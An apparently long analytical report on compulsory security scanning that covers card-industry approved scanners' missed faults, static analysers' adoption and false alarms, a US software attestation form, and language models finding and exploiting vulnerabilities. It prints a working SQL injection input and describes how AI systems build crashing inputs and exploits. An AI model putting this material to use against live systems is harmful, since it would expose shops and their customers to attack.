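A merchant who bought all three approved engines would have found no more faults than with Scanner 2, the best of them, alone. All three missed the same eight faults, which were the only ones Scanner 2 missed. If the misses had been independent, the expected number of shared misses would have been 1.5, and the other two engines would have caught six or seven of the eight. This test suggests that a market with many approved vendors may not cover each vendor's gaps.

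A different type of tool helped a little. The researchers tested four general website scanners on the seven faults. The two commercial ones, from the same companies as Scanners 2 and 5, found none. Of the two open-source scanners, one found the unencrypted connection and the other found the SQL injection flaw in the customer login. None of the nine tools found the other five faults.

Each scanner sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, and the researchers could see from the traffic that it was testing for SQL injection and cross-site scripting. The number of requests was a poor guide to quality, since Scanners 1 and 4 sent more than twice as many as Scanner 2 and found fewer faults.

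The overlap depends partly on which flaws the researchers planted. Six of the seven shared misses were flaws in the shop's own program rather than the standard server software around it, and a test with fewer flaws of that type would have produced fewer shared misses. Such flaws differ from shop to shop, which may make them harder for any scanner to recognise. Experiments on separate checkers explain more generally why misses cluster.

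### The survey of 1,203 real shops

The researchers also looked for these faults in real shops. They could not attack live websites, so they wrote a scanner that made 17 checks with as few requests as possible. In May 2019 they ran it on 1,203 sites that took card payments, and 94% had at least one of the faults. Of these 1,203 sites, 86% had at least one fault that should have disqualified them under the standard, and 43% had two or more such faults. The researchers checked the results for 100 of the sites by hand and found one false alarm.

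The 86% is weaker evidence against the scanners than it looks. Rahaman and colleagues assumed that most of the shops had passed their scans, because banks require it, but could not confirm this for most of them. Some shops may have introduced the faults after passing, and some banks may never have read the reports. The figure also depends heavily on one fault. At 63% of the sites, the main page loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking them for tampering. Only Scanner 2 had flagged this in the test shop. The figure would be lower than 86% if this fault did not disqualify a shop.

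The survey offers weak evidence that compulsory scans remove the faults they catch. None of the services certified the test shop until the default database password and the openly browsable folders were gone, and the researchers found neither fault in any of the 1,203 real shops. But 14% of the real shops failed to force an encrypted connection, the fault that every service had missed.

But the pattern does not always hold. All the approved engines required an update to an old version of OpenSSH, a remote-access program, yet 112 of the 116 real shops that exposed the program to the internet were running a version the researchers classed as vulnerable. Default passwords may also be rare for reasons unrelated to scanning. The study did not compare these shops with similar ones that never had to scan, which would have helped show whether scanning was the reason.

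### In defence of the scans

Because scanners work on live shops, the Council's early *Technical and Operational Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors (ASVs)* allow only tests that do not damage a customer's systems or data, and rule out anything that would make a system restart. When Rahaman and colleagues sent the Council their results, its representative replied that such limits make some vulnerabilities hard to test for from outside. This is a fair excuse for missing an SQL injection flaw, since the surest way to find one is to send the database hostile commands. The limits do not excuse missing the unencrypted connection, though, because the researchers' own scanner could detect it on live sites by opening an ordinary connection and seeing where it led.

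The Council also never presented the scan as a complete check. *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) compares scanning to turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, and a penetration test to trying to pick the lock. The standard has separate requirements for penetration tests and describes their best outcome as a catalogue of weaknesses, with no pass or fail. The largest merchants must also have an on-site audit.

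These further checks also have limits. The American retailer Target leaked the details of 40 million cards in 2013 although it had been marked compliant. The weakness was in its internal networks, which an external scan does not test. The breach shows that a large company can satisfy the standard on paper and still be insecure, though one case does not show that audits are useless. For small shops that need no audit, the scan is usually the only part of the process in which somebody else looks at their systems.

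The best argument for the scans is that merchants had to fix faults to pass. Every service required at least three repairs, and the approved ones required between 10 and 21. A florist with a website and no security staff would probably have found almost none of those faults alone. In that case *r* exceeds *h*, the share that people find without the tool, so even the weakest scanner leaves the florist better off, however it affects the florist's vigilance.

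A shop with good engineers has more to lose. If its engineers would have found 70% of the faults unaided, and the shop does only the minimum needed to pass Scanner 1, they must still find about 54% of the remaining faults to match that 70%. They may well do so, but the study didn't measure it. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that certification may give merchants a false sense of security, which is plausible, but their experiment included no merchants. The study provides good evidence about what scanners find and what they let through, but doesn't test whether people relax after a pass.

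### Why weak scanners survive

Merchants choose and pay their own scanning vendor, and most of them want a certificate. The researchers point out that a strict vendor may lose frustrated customers to a lenient one. The Council can counteract this because it controls the list of vendors, and it told the researchers that it routinely warns or removes vendors based on feedback from their customers. But customers seem an unreliable source for identifying lenient vendors. Merchants will complain if they fail a scan unfairly, but they have little reason to report passing too easily and may not know that they did.

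An annual test on planted faults is a better safeguard if vendors cannot learn the answers. The Council said it constantly updates its test networks to prevent this, and it passed the study to the companies that run those networks. Yet the approved scanners had all passed such a test and still missed at least eight of the faults in the researchers' shop. Either the Council's test contained few faults of the types the scanners missed, or a vendor could pass without finding them.

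Independent testing could reveal the difference, but the vendors' terms discourage it. The researchers had to conceal the scanners' names because some vendors forbid customers to publish benchmark results. A merchant who reads the study learns that one approved scanner left 7 faults and another left 18, but not which to buy. A regulator that makes AI scanning compulsory could refuse to accept any tool whose vendor imposes such terms. This would cost little and let buyers compare tools on recall as well as price.

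### Changes since the study

The measurements are from 2019, and vendors have had years to improve, so they are not reliable estimates of the recall of today's scanners. The standard has also changed. The Council retired version 4.0 at the end of 2024, leaving 4.0.1 as the only active version, according to *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2024). The compliance company SecureTrust, in *PCI 4.0 Requirements*, counts 51 requirements that began as optional good practice and became mandatory on 31 March 2025.

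One of these changes addresses a cause of low recall. When a company scans its internal network, the scanner must now log in to every system that allows it, because some vulnerabilities can't be detected without an account. Companies must also deal with the less serious weaknesses that internal scans find on a timetable based on their own risk analysis. Neither change applies to the approved vendors' external scans. A shop can still pass those with any number of weaknesses scored below 4.0, as long as none is an automatic failure.

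The Council has also extended the external scan to more shops. Many small merchants leave payments to a specialist company, and their own websites only link to its payment page or display it in a frame. These merchants fill in a short questionnaire, SAQ A, which did not previously include the scan. *PCI DSS v4 Update*, by the consultancy Bridewell, dates the change to April 2024. The Council made the change because breaches were hitting such merchants "at alarming rates", according to its *Resource Guide Vulnerability Scans and Approved Scanning Vendors*. A criminal who takes over the shop's page can tamper with the link and steal card details as customers type them.

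The scan's value to these shops depends on whether it finds the faults that let a criminal tamper with the page. In 2019, four of the five engines reported nothing about unverified scripts, and all five missed the cross-site scripting flaw. Extending the requirement was a natural response to the breaches, but it would help much more if vendors had to find those faults to pass the approval test.

The Council first planned detailed rules on scripts as well. One of them, Requirement 6.4.3, makes merchants document and track the scripts on their payment pages, as the vendor SecurityMetrics explains in *A Guide to New Requirements in PCI DSS 4.0.1*. In January 2025, about two months before the rules took effect, the Council revised its SAQ A questionnaire. Merchants who use it no longer have to meet Requirement 6.4.3 or a companion rule, 11.6.1, according to Akamai's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025). Instead,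 each must confirm that its site is "not susceptible to attacks from scripts", a criterion the Council quotes in *FAQ Clarifies New SAQ A Eligibility Criteria for E-Commerce Merchants* (2025).

This replaced a rule about method with a rule about results, but few owners of small shops can judge whether their site is open to script attacks. Some will buy a product that promises to protect them, and Akamai's article describes how its own products can help. Others will probably confirm that their site is safe from these attacks because their last quarterly scan was clean. Judging by the 2019 results, a clean scan would have been poor evidence for that. Shops can therefore end up relying on the same tool as before to show that they meet a rule about results, without anyone having checked that the tool can show this.

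### The Council's position on AI

PCI DSS 4.0.1 does not require AI tools. The PCI Security Standards Council's AI guidance is mainly about assessors using AI to audit merchants. The accounting firm Wolf & Company dates the first version to 17 March 2025 in *What the PCI Security Standards Council's AI Guidance Means for Assessors* (2025). In *New Guidance Integrating Artificial Intelligence into PCI Assessments*, the Council expects AI to save time reviewing documents and preparing work papers and reports, but warns of false positives, incorrect assumptions and biases. Its main principle is that AI is "a tool, not an assessor", so human assessors remain responsible for every finding and final decision.

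The software company Fieldguide summarises assessors' duties in *Revolutionizing PCI DSS Assessments*, a presentation hosted on the Council's website. Assessors should disclose where they use AI, get the client's explicit consent, and review and document everything the AI produces to the same standard as human work.

The Council is thus more cautious about AI than SEBI, but it has less control over the quality of AI tools than over that of scanners. A scanning vendor must find planted flaws every year to stay on the list. The Council's AI guidelines, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), include a section headed "Non-Endorsement of AI Products or Services" and make assessors responsible for overseeing the tools they use. An assessor's firm must therefore judge for itself whether a tool is good enough, much as the ECB leaves that judgement to each bank.

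Human responsibility may not protect *k* either. Suppose an assessor used to read 300 pages of a merchant's security records and now reads a language model's ten-page summary. However carefully they review the summary, they can't notice a problem that the model left out. They would have to go back to the records, which would remove much of the time saved.

The Council could measure this with a method it already uses for scanners. It could plant 30 violations in an imaginary merchant's records and give the records to two groups of assessors, one with an AI tool and one without. If the group with the tool found fewer of the violations that the tool had missed, the difference would show how much the tool had reduced the assessors' attention.

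## Static analysis tools: who adopts them, and what they miss

The card industry's scanners probe a shop from outside and can only infer how the program behind the web page works. A static analyser examines the program's code without running it, so it has a better chance of finding flaws like the SQL injection in the test shop's login pages. Researchers have published security analysers since at least 2000, long before language models could do the same job, so there is a good deal of evidence about how companies choose these tools and what they do with the alarms. From 2022 until January 2026, US government policy also pushed federal software suppliers towards automated tools of this kind.

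### Following a visitor's input to the database

Suppose a shop's website has a page for looking up customers by name:

```
name  = web_form.read("name")
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
database.run(query)
```

The first line reads what the visitor typed, the second pastes it into a database command, and the third runs the command. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` gets the whole customer list, because the first quotation mark ends the name early and the database treats the rest as part of the command.

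An analyser can find this flaw by taint analysis. It has a list of sources, where untrusted data enter a program, and a list of sinks, where such data can do harm. It converts the code into a graph of how values pass from line to line. It then marks `name` as tainted because it comes from a source, marks `query` because it contains `name`, and raises an alarm when `query` reaches the database. If the programmer had first passed `name` through a function that the tool recognises as making input harmless, the tool would have removed the mark and raised no alarm.

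Suppose instead that the shop's programmers wrote their own function, `clean`, to make the name harmless. The tool may be unable to determine whether `clean` works. If it treats all such functions as safe, it will miss the flaw in every shop whose function is faulty, but if it treats them all as unsafe, it will raise a false alarm in every shop whose function is sound. The same problem arises when a program stores one tainted value in a list of a thousand. A tool that can't track each entry separately may mark the whole list as tainted, including the 999 harmless values.

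Faster computers cannot remove this trade-off entirely. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. If the database line comes after a long calculation, the visitor's input reaches it only if the calculation finishes, so a tool that always answered correctly could also decide whether any calculation finishes, which Turing showed is impossible. A tool that always gives an answer must therefore be wrong about some programs, and its designers can only influence whether its errors are mostly missed faults or mostly false alarms.

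### What the analysers cover

A rule that required only "a static analyser" would admit tools of very different scope. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 security analysers from papers published by the end of 2024. Together the tools could detect 161 types of weakness, but the average tool detected 2.75. Many looked for injection flaws and memory errors, but few looked for insecure design or bad configuration. Of the 191 that tracked the flow of data, 53 did so only within a single function and ignored or approximated calls to other functions. Such a tool could miss the flaw in the customer page if one function read the form and another ran the query.

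These are tools from research papers, and many commercial products check for far more. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examined SonarQube, a popular product that had 618 rules for Java at the time. But a long list of rules does not guarantee high recall. The paper cites research by Habib and colleagues in which analysers found only 4.5% of a collection of real faults in Java programs. The collection consists of general bugs, so 4.5% is not an estimate of recall for vulnerabilities. Researchers conducting studies of this kind attribute most of the misses to faults that no rule covered or that depended on what the particular program was supposed to do. Precision can be just as poor. In a study by Wedyan and colleagues, also cited in the paper, 96% of warnings were spurious, which means 24 false alarms for every correct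 warning.

Of the 246 papers on security flaws that Hermann and colleagues reviewed, only 39 reported recall and 43 reported precision, while 182 showed only that the tool could find something. Recall is hard to measure because it requires a complete list of the flaws in a program, and nobody has one for most real software. Researchers often picked the test programs themselves, and test sets of real projects most often contained between five and nine projects. Only 11.8% of the papers reported a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and 147 discussed no limitations. A regulator would find little in these papers on which to base a minimum recall for static analysers.

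Users' complaints are a poor guide to the faults a tool misses, because they are mostly about false alarms. Cui and colleagues collected 350 errors that the developers of three Java analysers had confirmed and fixed, of which 270 were false alarms and 80 were missed faults. But users see every false alarm, and learn of a missed fault only if something else reveals it. When the researchers searched for errors with an automated method that compares a tool's results on related programs, they found 14 new ones, of which 12 were missed faults. The sample is small and the method may be better at finding missed faults, but the reversal suggests that developers who rely on complaints will hear too little about the faults their tools miss.

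In 101 of the 350 cases, the cause was simply that the analyser did not properly handle a feature of the Java language or one of its libraries. Two programmers can therefore make the same mistake and get different results from the same tool if one of them uses a newer notation.

### The same code, a different answer

Each of those 350 repairs also changed what the tool reported about some programs. In *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024) call this the "new version new answer" problem and warn that a simple update can produce wildly different results.

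Suppose the maker of payroll software scans a release in March and gets no alarms. In June it scans the same code with a new version of the tool and gets 40. Some of the 40 may be real flaws that the old version missed, and others may be false alarms. An update can also make a report look better, if the vendor has narrowed a rule that raised many false alarms. A company that needs a clean report may be tempted to keep using whichever version raises fewer alarms.

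A clean report is hard to interpret without the tool's version and settings. So is evidence about the tool, since a recall figure for one version may not hold for the next. This complicates any scheme, such as aviation's, for qualifying tools before relying on them.

But updates also make it easy to check old scans. The payroll company can scan its March release with the June version and have engineers investigate the new alarms. If seven of them are real, the March scan missed at least seven flaws, which the company could not have learned from the March report alone. The true number may be much higher, since both versions may miss the same flaws.

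### The American attestation form

In May 2021, Executive Order 14028 gave the US standards institute, NIST, 60 days to recommend minimum standards for software testing. Black, Guttman and Okun (2021), in *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, set out eleven techniques, including using a static code scanner "to look for top bugs". They also recommended running a fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program unexpected inputs), writing tests that exercise at least 80% of the code, and fixing the most important bugs. They presented the list as things developers should already have been doing, a lower bar than best practice, and as a possible basis for later mandates.

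Together, NIST's recommendations partly offset the weaknesses of static analysis. They included tests that run the program, which produce few false alarms and can expose faults that an analyser misses. NIST also recommended threat modelling, or working out who might attack a system and how. This can identify short passages of risky code, typically under 100 lines, that are worth reviewing manually. A company that followed all the recommendations would have kept people looking for flaws after the analyser had finished.

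The requirement that followed was much vaguer. In September 2022 the White House budget office, OMB, issued a memorandum, amended in June 2023, that normally let federal agencies use covered software only if its producer attested to certain secure practices. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) required the producer to confirm that it "employs automated tools or comparable processes that check for security vulnerabilities", both continuously and before each release. A static analyser would satisfy this, but so would other kinds of scanner, and "comparable processes" arguably left room for manual review.

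The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign the form, and a wilfully false statement could be a crime. Companies could instead submit an assessment by an approved outside assessor. A company that could not attest to everything could still sell its software if it explained how it would reduce the risk and the agency requested an extension or waiver from OMB.

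The form had space for the name and version of the product, but none for the name, version or findings of the tool. CISA estimated that completing the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. One form could cover everything a company made, and it remained binding for future versions until the company reported that its practices had changed. So a supplier with ten security engineers and a supplier that ran a free scanner every night could have signed identical forms. The threat of prosecution gave executives a reason to make sure the scans took place.

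Two other parts of the form were more useful. Suppliers had to have a policy or process for dealing with the vulnerabilities they discovered before releasing a product, which may have helped to keep *r* up. They also had to run a programme for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and those reports could show a company what its tools had missed.

On 23 January 2026 OMB's director, Russell Vought, withdrew the requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), he called it "unproven and burdensome" and said it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also argued that it diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own software and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, but each must now set its own policy based on its assessment of the risks. The administration had already retracted a plan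 to write the form into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

The complaint about compliance is reasonable, since suppliers made promises on the form but reported no results. "Unproven" is fair too, but the two-page memorandum gives no evidence that the form failed or that agencies will do better on their own. OMB could have kept the requirement and asked suppliers for better evidence, such as how many reported vulnerabilities their tools should have caught.

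Comparing agencies that keep the form with those that drop it may not show whether the form works. A supplier usually sells the same product to many agencies, so a single agency that still requires the form could be enough to keep the supplier scanning that product. The two groups might then have equally secure software even if the form worked well.

*SWE-185*, a requirement in revision D of NASA's software rules, made project managers verify that code met the project's secure coding standard "by using the results from static analysis tool(s)". Manual inspection was acceptable if no tool worked with the standard. Using an analyser this way is sensible if the standard consists of specific rules, such as a ban on a dangerous function, because a tool can check those reliably.

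### How companies choose a tool

Companies rarely test static analysis tools before adopting them. For *False negative* (2023), Ami, Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners from fields including finance, healthcare, law enforcement and open-source software. Only one, an engineer who worked on automobile sensors, described a thorough selection. The engineer's company started with 10 to 15 tools, narrowed them to four and compared those on its own benchmark. Six of the others had relied only on popularity, good documentation or ease of use, and four had chosen a tool that somebody already knew. Most interviewees had never heard of the public benchmarks, and those who had generally distrusted them. One, who worked on a security-testing product, said vendors put odd cases into benchmarks because their own tool happens to catch them.

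Companies sometimes chose a tool for compliance reasons. An engineer at a financial technology company thought the company had picked its analyser because of PCI DSS or some other regulation, but could not remember which. The engineer estimated that 80% of the tool's alarms were false and said the real ones were seldom serious. This is one person's account, but it shows how a company may install a tool to meet a requirement even if nobody there is impressed by it.

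Cost and blame also affect which tools companies adopt. *How far are German companies in improving security through static program analysis* (Piskachev, Dziwok and colleagues, 2022) draws on 256 survey responses and 17 interviews with product owners and executives, all from 2019. Most of the popular tools were free or had a free version, although nearly all the managers said money was available for commercial ones. Developers rarely asked for it, and one executive suggested this was because somebody will eventually want to see results from a €6,000 tool, whereas nobody asks what a free one has achieved. A product owner saw an advantage in paying a vendor: "If anything goes wrong, it's their fault".

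A tool requirement could strengthen both motives. A company that only wants to comply can install a free analyser that nobody will ask about, or buy an expensive one and feel that the vendor and the regulator are now responsible.

### Why teams stop using them

About half of the German respondents used static analysis (114 of the 220 who answered that question). These users were fairly positive about their tools, with 70% saying that the tools regularly found real problems and 81% saying that the messages helped to fix them. But 57% complained of too many false warnings, and only 69% said that they could tell which warnings were real. The remaining 31% are a problem for *r*, because a developer who can't recognise a real warning may dismiss it.

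Only about a third of teams ran automatic security checks at each release, and 11 of 63 respondents reported an official security review before each one. The actual rates in Germany may have been even lower, since Piskachev and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts, industry networks and a technology publisher, and people recruited this way are probably more interested in the subject than most.

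False alarms are the most common complaint in the research literature as well. Wadhams and colleagues reviewed 89 papers and found that over two-thirds mentioned them, nearly twice as many as mentioned the next most common problem, poorly presented output. In some of the papers, an organisation chooses and sets up an analyser, the upkeep turns out to be more work than expected, and developers use the tool less and less until it no longer serves its purpose. The review counts papers that mention a problem, so it doesn't measure how many teams give up on their tools.

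When a team abandons a voluntary tool, the scans stop and a manager can notice. If a regulator required the tool, the scans and reports would continue even if nobody read them, and the team's records would look the same as those of a team that investigated every alarm.

Developers can also silence individual alarms. They usually put a false alarm on an ignore list so that it does not come back. This saves a lot of work, but one of Ami and colleagues' interviewees warned that developers may dismiss a new, real problem because it looks like something they have dismissed before. Every wrong entry on the list lowers *r* until someone removes it.

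### Relying on someone else to catch the rest

Almost all the practitioners interviewed said they would rather have false alarms than missed faults. The engineer who worked on automobile sensors didn't mind ten false alarms but said that a false negative "is going to kill you". Several would accept 80% false alarms or more, well above the 20% limit that researchers often recommend. Their tolerance depended on some of the alarms being real, which may reconcile it with the complaints in the other studies. A developer of open-source server software would go through 100 false alarms to find genuine problems, but had given up on analysers that found none.

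Yet hardly any of the interviewees tried to find out what their tools missed. They valued static analysis because it catches things that human reviewers overlook, but most were not very worried about faults that the tool overlooked, because they expected human reviewers to catch those. Ami and colleagues call this a paradox and think it creates a false sense of security.

This is not strictly a contradiction, because if reviewers are good at spotting design mistakes and the tool is good at spotting unsafe database queries, each can catch what the other misses. In terms of the break-even test, the interviewees were assuming that *k*, the share of the remaining faults that people catch, was high, but they had little evidence for it. One engineer at a large company said that nobody there reported missed faults or checked for them. The engineer's confidence in the tools came from user ratings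 and the number of people who had starred them online.

Even a developer who discovers a missed fault may not tell the vendor. Some interviewees had reported problems and got no response. Others could not share the code that would demonstrate the fault. The engineer at the financial technology company said the state bank strictly regulated what they could share with outsiders. Financial regulators that require scanning may therefore be making it harder for vendors to improve the scanners. A confidentiality agreement can solve this, and the automobile engineer's company had one that let the vendor look at its source code.

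### When compulsion helps and when it backfires

Some of the interviews support making analysis compulsory. Managers at the automobile engineer's company once skipped two analysers because a fix was minor. The fix contained a vulnerability that static analysis could have detected, and it cost the company a couple of million (the engineer did not give the currency). Another engineer's former employer ignored security unless the client insisted on it. A third engineer, whose company served the government and needed certification, said the company would block a release if the security team found a vulnerability the day before. The outside obligation seems to have given the security team there the power to stop a release.

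Other interviews suggest that people may evade a tool when they need to pass its checks. The engineer whose former employer had ignored security also said that his or her team, under extreme pressure, once had to get around the analyser's checks because the security team would not otherwise approve the work. Another interviewee said that one of six colleagues would try to evade the tool. Most interviewees thought that code review and company policy would prevent serious harm from this, and perhaps they usually do. But a review done under the same deadline pressure may not be very careful.

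Neither the interviews nor the German survey compared teams that had to use an analyser with similar teams that chose to. The sample of 20 interviewees is also too small, and drawn too heavily from the researchers' contacts, to show how common evasion is. The interviews do suggest that a requirement works better when it gives someone the authority to delay a release than when it only makes a clean report a condition of shipping.

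Google invested in static analysis for its own reasons. Wadhams and colleagues cite a study of a Google "fixit", a campaign built around the analyser FindBugs, and report that developers resolved many overlooked vulnerabilities once FindBugs alerted them. Google also built a platform called Tricorder to run many different analysers on its code. If a reluctant supplier got worse results after being required to use such tools, compulsion would not be the only reason. Google has unusually skilled engineers and plenty of money, and an organised campaign gives people time to deal with warnings that they might otherwise ignore.

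The timing of alarms may also matter, and regulators and developers could prefer different times. In the German survey, 160 of 239 respondents most wanted to see warnings in the program where they write code, ahead of an internal website or a ticket system. This lets them fix a mistake while they still remember what they were doing. Most of the executives preferred the analysis to run automatically whenever the software is built. A regulator would probably prefer this too, because an automated step leaves a record. Piskachev and colleagues recommend that vendors support both, and a rule requiring evidence from the build should not lead companies to switch off the earlier warnings.

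Requiring a tool also changes what a dismissed alarm means. Some researchers count any alarm that a developer chooses not to act on as an "effective false positive", and vendors can use this measure to make their tools less annoying. That is reasonable where developers use the tool because they want to find flaws. But developers who need a clean report to meet a deadline have a reason to dismiss real alarms, and if a vendor tunes the tool to match those dismissals, it will report fewer real flaws. Most of Ami and colleagues' interviewees already opposed letting developers decide what counts as false. A company that has to scan could ask somebody outside the team to recheck a random sample of 50 dismissed alarms every few months. If ten turned out to be real, about a fifth of all the alarms the team had dismissed would probably need another look.

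## How accurately language models find vulnerabilities

A developer who dismisses a static analyser's alarm is often guessing, because nobody has run the code to see whether the fault is real. A language model can write an input that should trigger the fault, run the program and observe the result. By late 2026, most alarms from AI tools that worked this way were real, which is rarely true of conventional analysers. There is much less evidence about the faults these tools miss, and the value of a clean report depends on those faults.

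### Labelling code and proving a fault

"Vulnerability detection" can mean two tasks. In labelling, a model reads a piece of code, often a single function, and decides whether it is vulnerable. It cannot run the code and often cannot see the rest of the program. In searching, the model works as an agent that can open files and run commands, and it looks through a whole program for vulnerabilities.

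Suppose an image viewer reads a picture's size from the start of the file, reserves memory for that many pixels, and then copies in however many pixels the file contains. A model that labels code may flag the copying step because it resembles a common mistake, but this is a false alarm if another part of the viewer has already rejected files whose contents don't match the stated size. An agent can check by making a file that claims to hold 100 pixels but holds 10,000, and opening it in a copy of the viewer built with a sanitizer, a tool that halts a program when it misuses memory. If the sanitizer halts the viewer, the fault is real. Otherwise, the agent can try another file or stop investigating.

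Requiring an agent to trigger a fault before reporting it removes most false alarms, but gives no information about missed faults. An agent that reports nothing may have checked the wrong code, or identified the right line as suspect but failed to build a file that triggers the fault.

### High scores on bad data

Early research mostly tested whether models could label code as vulnerable or not, and flaws in the data made the results look better than they were. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested StarCoder2, an open model that had scored 68.26% on BigVul, a popular dataset. On PrimeVul, a cleaner dataset that the researchers built, the same model scored 3.09%. Both figures are F1 scores, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low.

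BigVul labelled every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, but programmers often tidy up nearby code in the same fix, so only about a quarter of the functions labelled vulnerable really were. In another problem case, 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in one dataset's test set also appeared in its training set, so a model could get those right from memory. PrimeVul removed the duplicates and tested models on newer code than they had trained on. It contained 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 non-vulnerable ones, which made the vulnerable share a more realistic 3%.

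Ding and colleagues also tested models on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other its repaired version. GPT-4 did no better than random guessing when reasoning step by step. A model that flags any function with complicated memory handling will flag both versions, so it can find many real flaws without distinguishing vulnerable code from repaired code.

Those models are now obsolete, but labelling is still hard for some newer ones. In *SecCodePRM* (2026), the open model GPT-oss-120B had fairly high precision but only moderate recall on code fragments. Labelling is hard partly because some vulnerabilities involve several functions, and even an expert who saw only one of those functions couldn't tell whether the code was vulnerable. Labelling scores are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will search a whole program.

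### DARPA's planted faults

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested how well AI systems find software vulnerabilities. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on copies of real programs in which the organisers had planted 63 faults. The systems found 54 of the faults (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% of the planted faults and patched 25%.

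The organisers knew which faults they had planted, so the 86% is a rare true measure of recall. But it counts a fault as found if any of the seven systems found it, and a company would normally buy only one. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, Team Atlanta, scored 79.6 points for proving faults and the last-placed team scored 1.5, yet a rule that required "an AI tool" would have accepted either team's system.

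In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, an ordinary fuzzer, which varies its inputs at random and uses no language model, found 34 of the 63 faults. The contestants' systems proved another 22, mostly thanks to language models. Some of those 22 were reachable only through a valid PDF or spreadsheet file, which random changes rarely produce. That leaves seven faults that neither the fuzzer nor any of the systems proved. Triggering two of them required encryption or similar calculations that the models kept getting wrong. Others were in a PDF program that kept stalling on one shallow fault before the systems could reach the deeper ones.

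The conditions made the faults easier to find. Every planted fault could be triggered by an input, and the organisers supplied harnesses, small programs that feed inputs to the code under test. For 30 of the faults, the systems also had information on which lines had recently changed. Those 30 included 15 of the 22 faults that the systems found and the fuzzer missed, so the results may be better evidence of how well the systems review new changes than of how well they search old code.

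Requiring proof also reduced recall somewhat. One fault crashed its program only on the second attempt, so systems that tried each input once discarded valid proofs. Another fault was detectable only with a particular sanitizer, which only one team used successfully.

Some systems missed faults because they had stopped working. The second- and third-placed systems show no activity after the middle of the contest, and Team Atlanta's system did not work on one of the Java programs at all. A crashed scanner reports no faults, so a company that runs scans every night and looks only at the alarms could mistake a crash for a clean result.

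The patches should be treated with the same caution. Zhang and colleagues gave two repair agents, both using a 2025 Claude model, the planted faults and proofs of them. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's, although all of these had passed the automatic tests. Some patches stopped an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions, without fixing the cause. A company that trusted such patches and counted closed alarms would overestimate *r*, the share of faults caught and then fixed.

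### Exploiting flaws and finding them

By June 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and its successor had nearly reached the highest achievable scores on several standard tests. One of these, CyberGym, gives the model a description of each of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities, and the model must produce a crash for each one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the benchmark as essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score about as high as the test's own defects allow. But the description tells the model what to look for, so CyberGym measures how well a model can demonstrate a known flaw.

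Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, includes both finding and patching vulnerabilities. On 5 November, Meta's Muse Wonder ranked first, passing 80.4% of the tests, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78.0% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.9%. Each test cost about $1 to $5 to run with these models and took under 20 minutes.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos produced working attacks on Firefox's JavaScript engine 181 times in several hundred attempts, compared with two for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*.

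The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear, because Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations, including Anthropic's partners, was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could reflect a better model or more searching, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The security company AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is closer to labelling code than to searching a million lines for a flaw.

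Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla had therefore found at most 27 with Opus 4.6. If nearly all of the 271 were already present in version 148, that was no more than about 9% of the combined total. The comparison between models is rough because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but it shows how many vulnerabilities a skilled security team could miss even when making serious use of a good model.

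### Thousands of findings

Anthropic also ran Mythos on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had listed 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, and reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those it rated as serious. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be as serious as the model had rated them. This precision is excellent by the standards of static analysis, where developers have tolerated tools whose warnings are wrong four times out of five.

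In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) questioned Anthropic's claim that over 91% of findings were real. Garrity, who works for the vulnerability data seller VulnCheck, counted 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones in Anthropic's public ledger. These counts do not refute the claim, because most of the ledger's 2,736 entries were still awaiting a confirmed fix. If all of those turn out to be real, the withdrawn findings will make up 9% of the ledger, which would match Anthropic's figure almost exactly.

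Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is stronger evidence. Among findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A bank that repairs flaws in the order Claude suggests would treat many minor ones as urgent. Epoch AI counted better judgement of severity among Mythos's main advantages, which may be true relative to earlier models.

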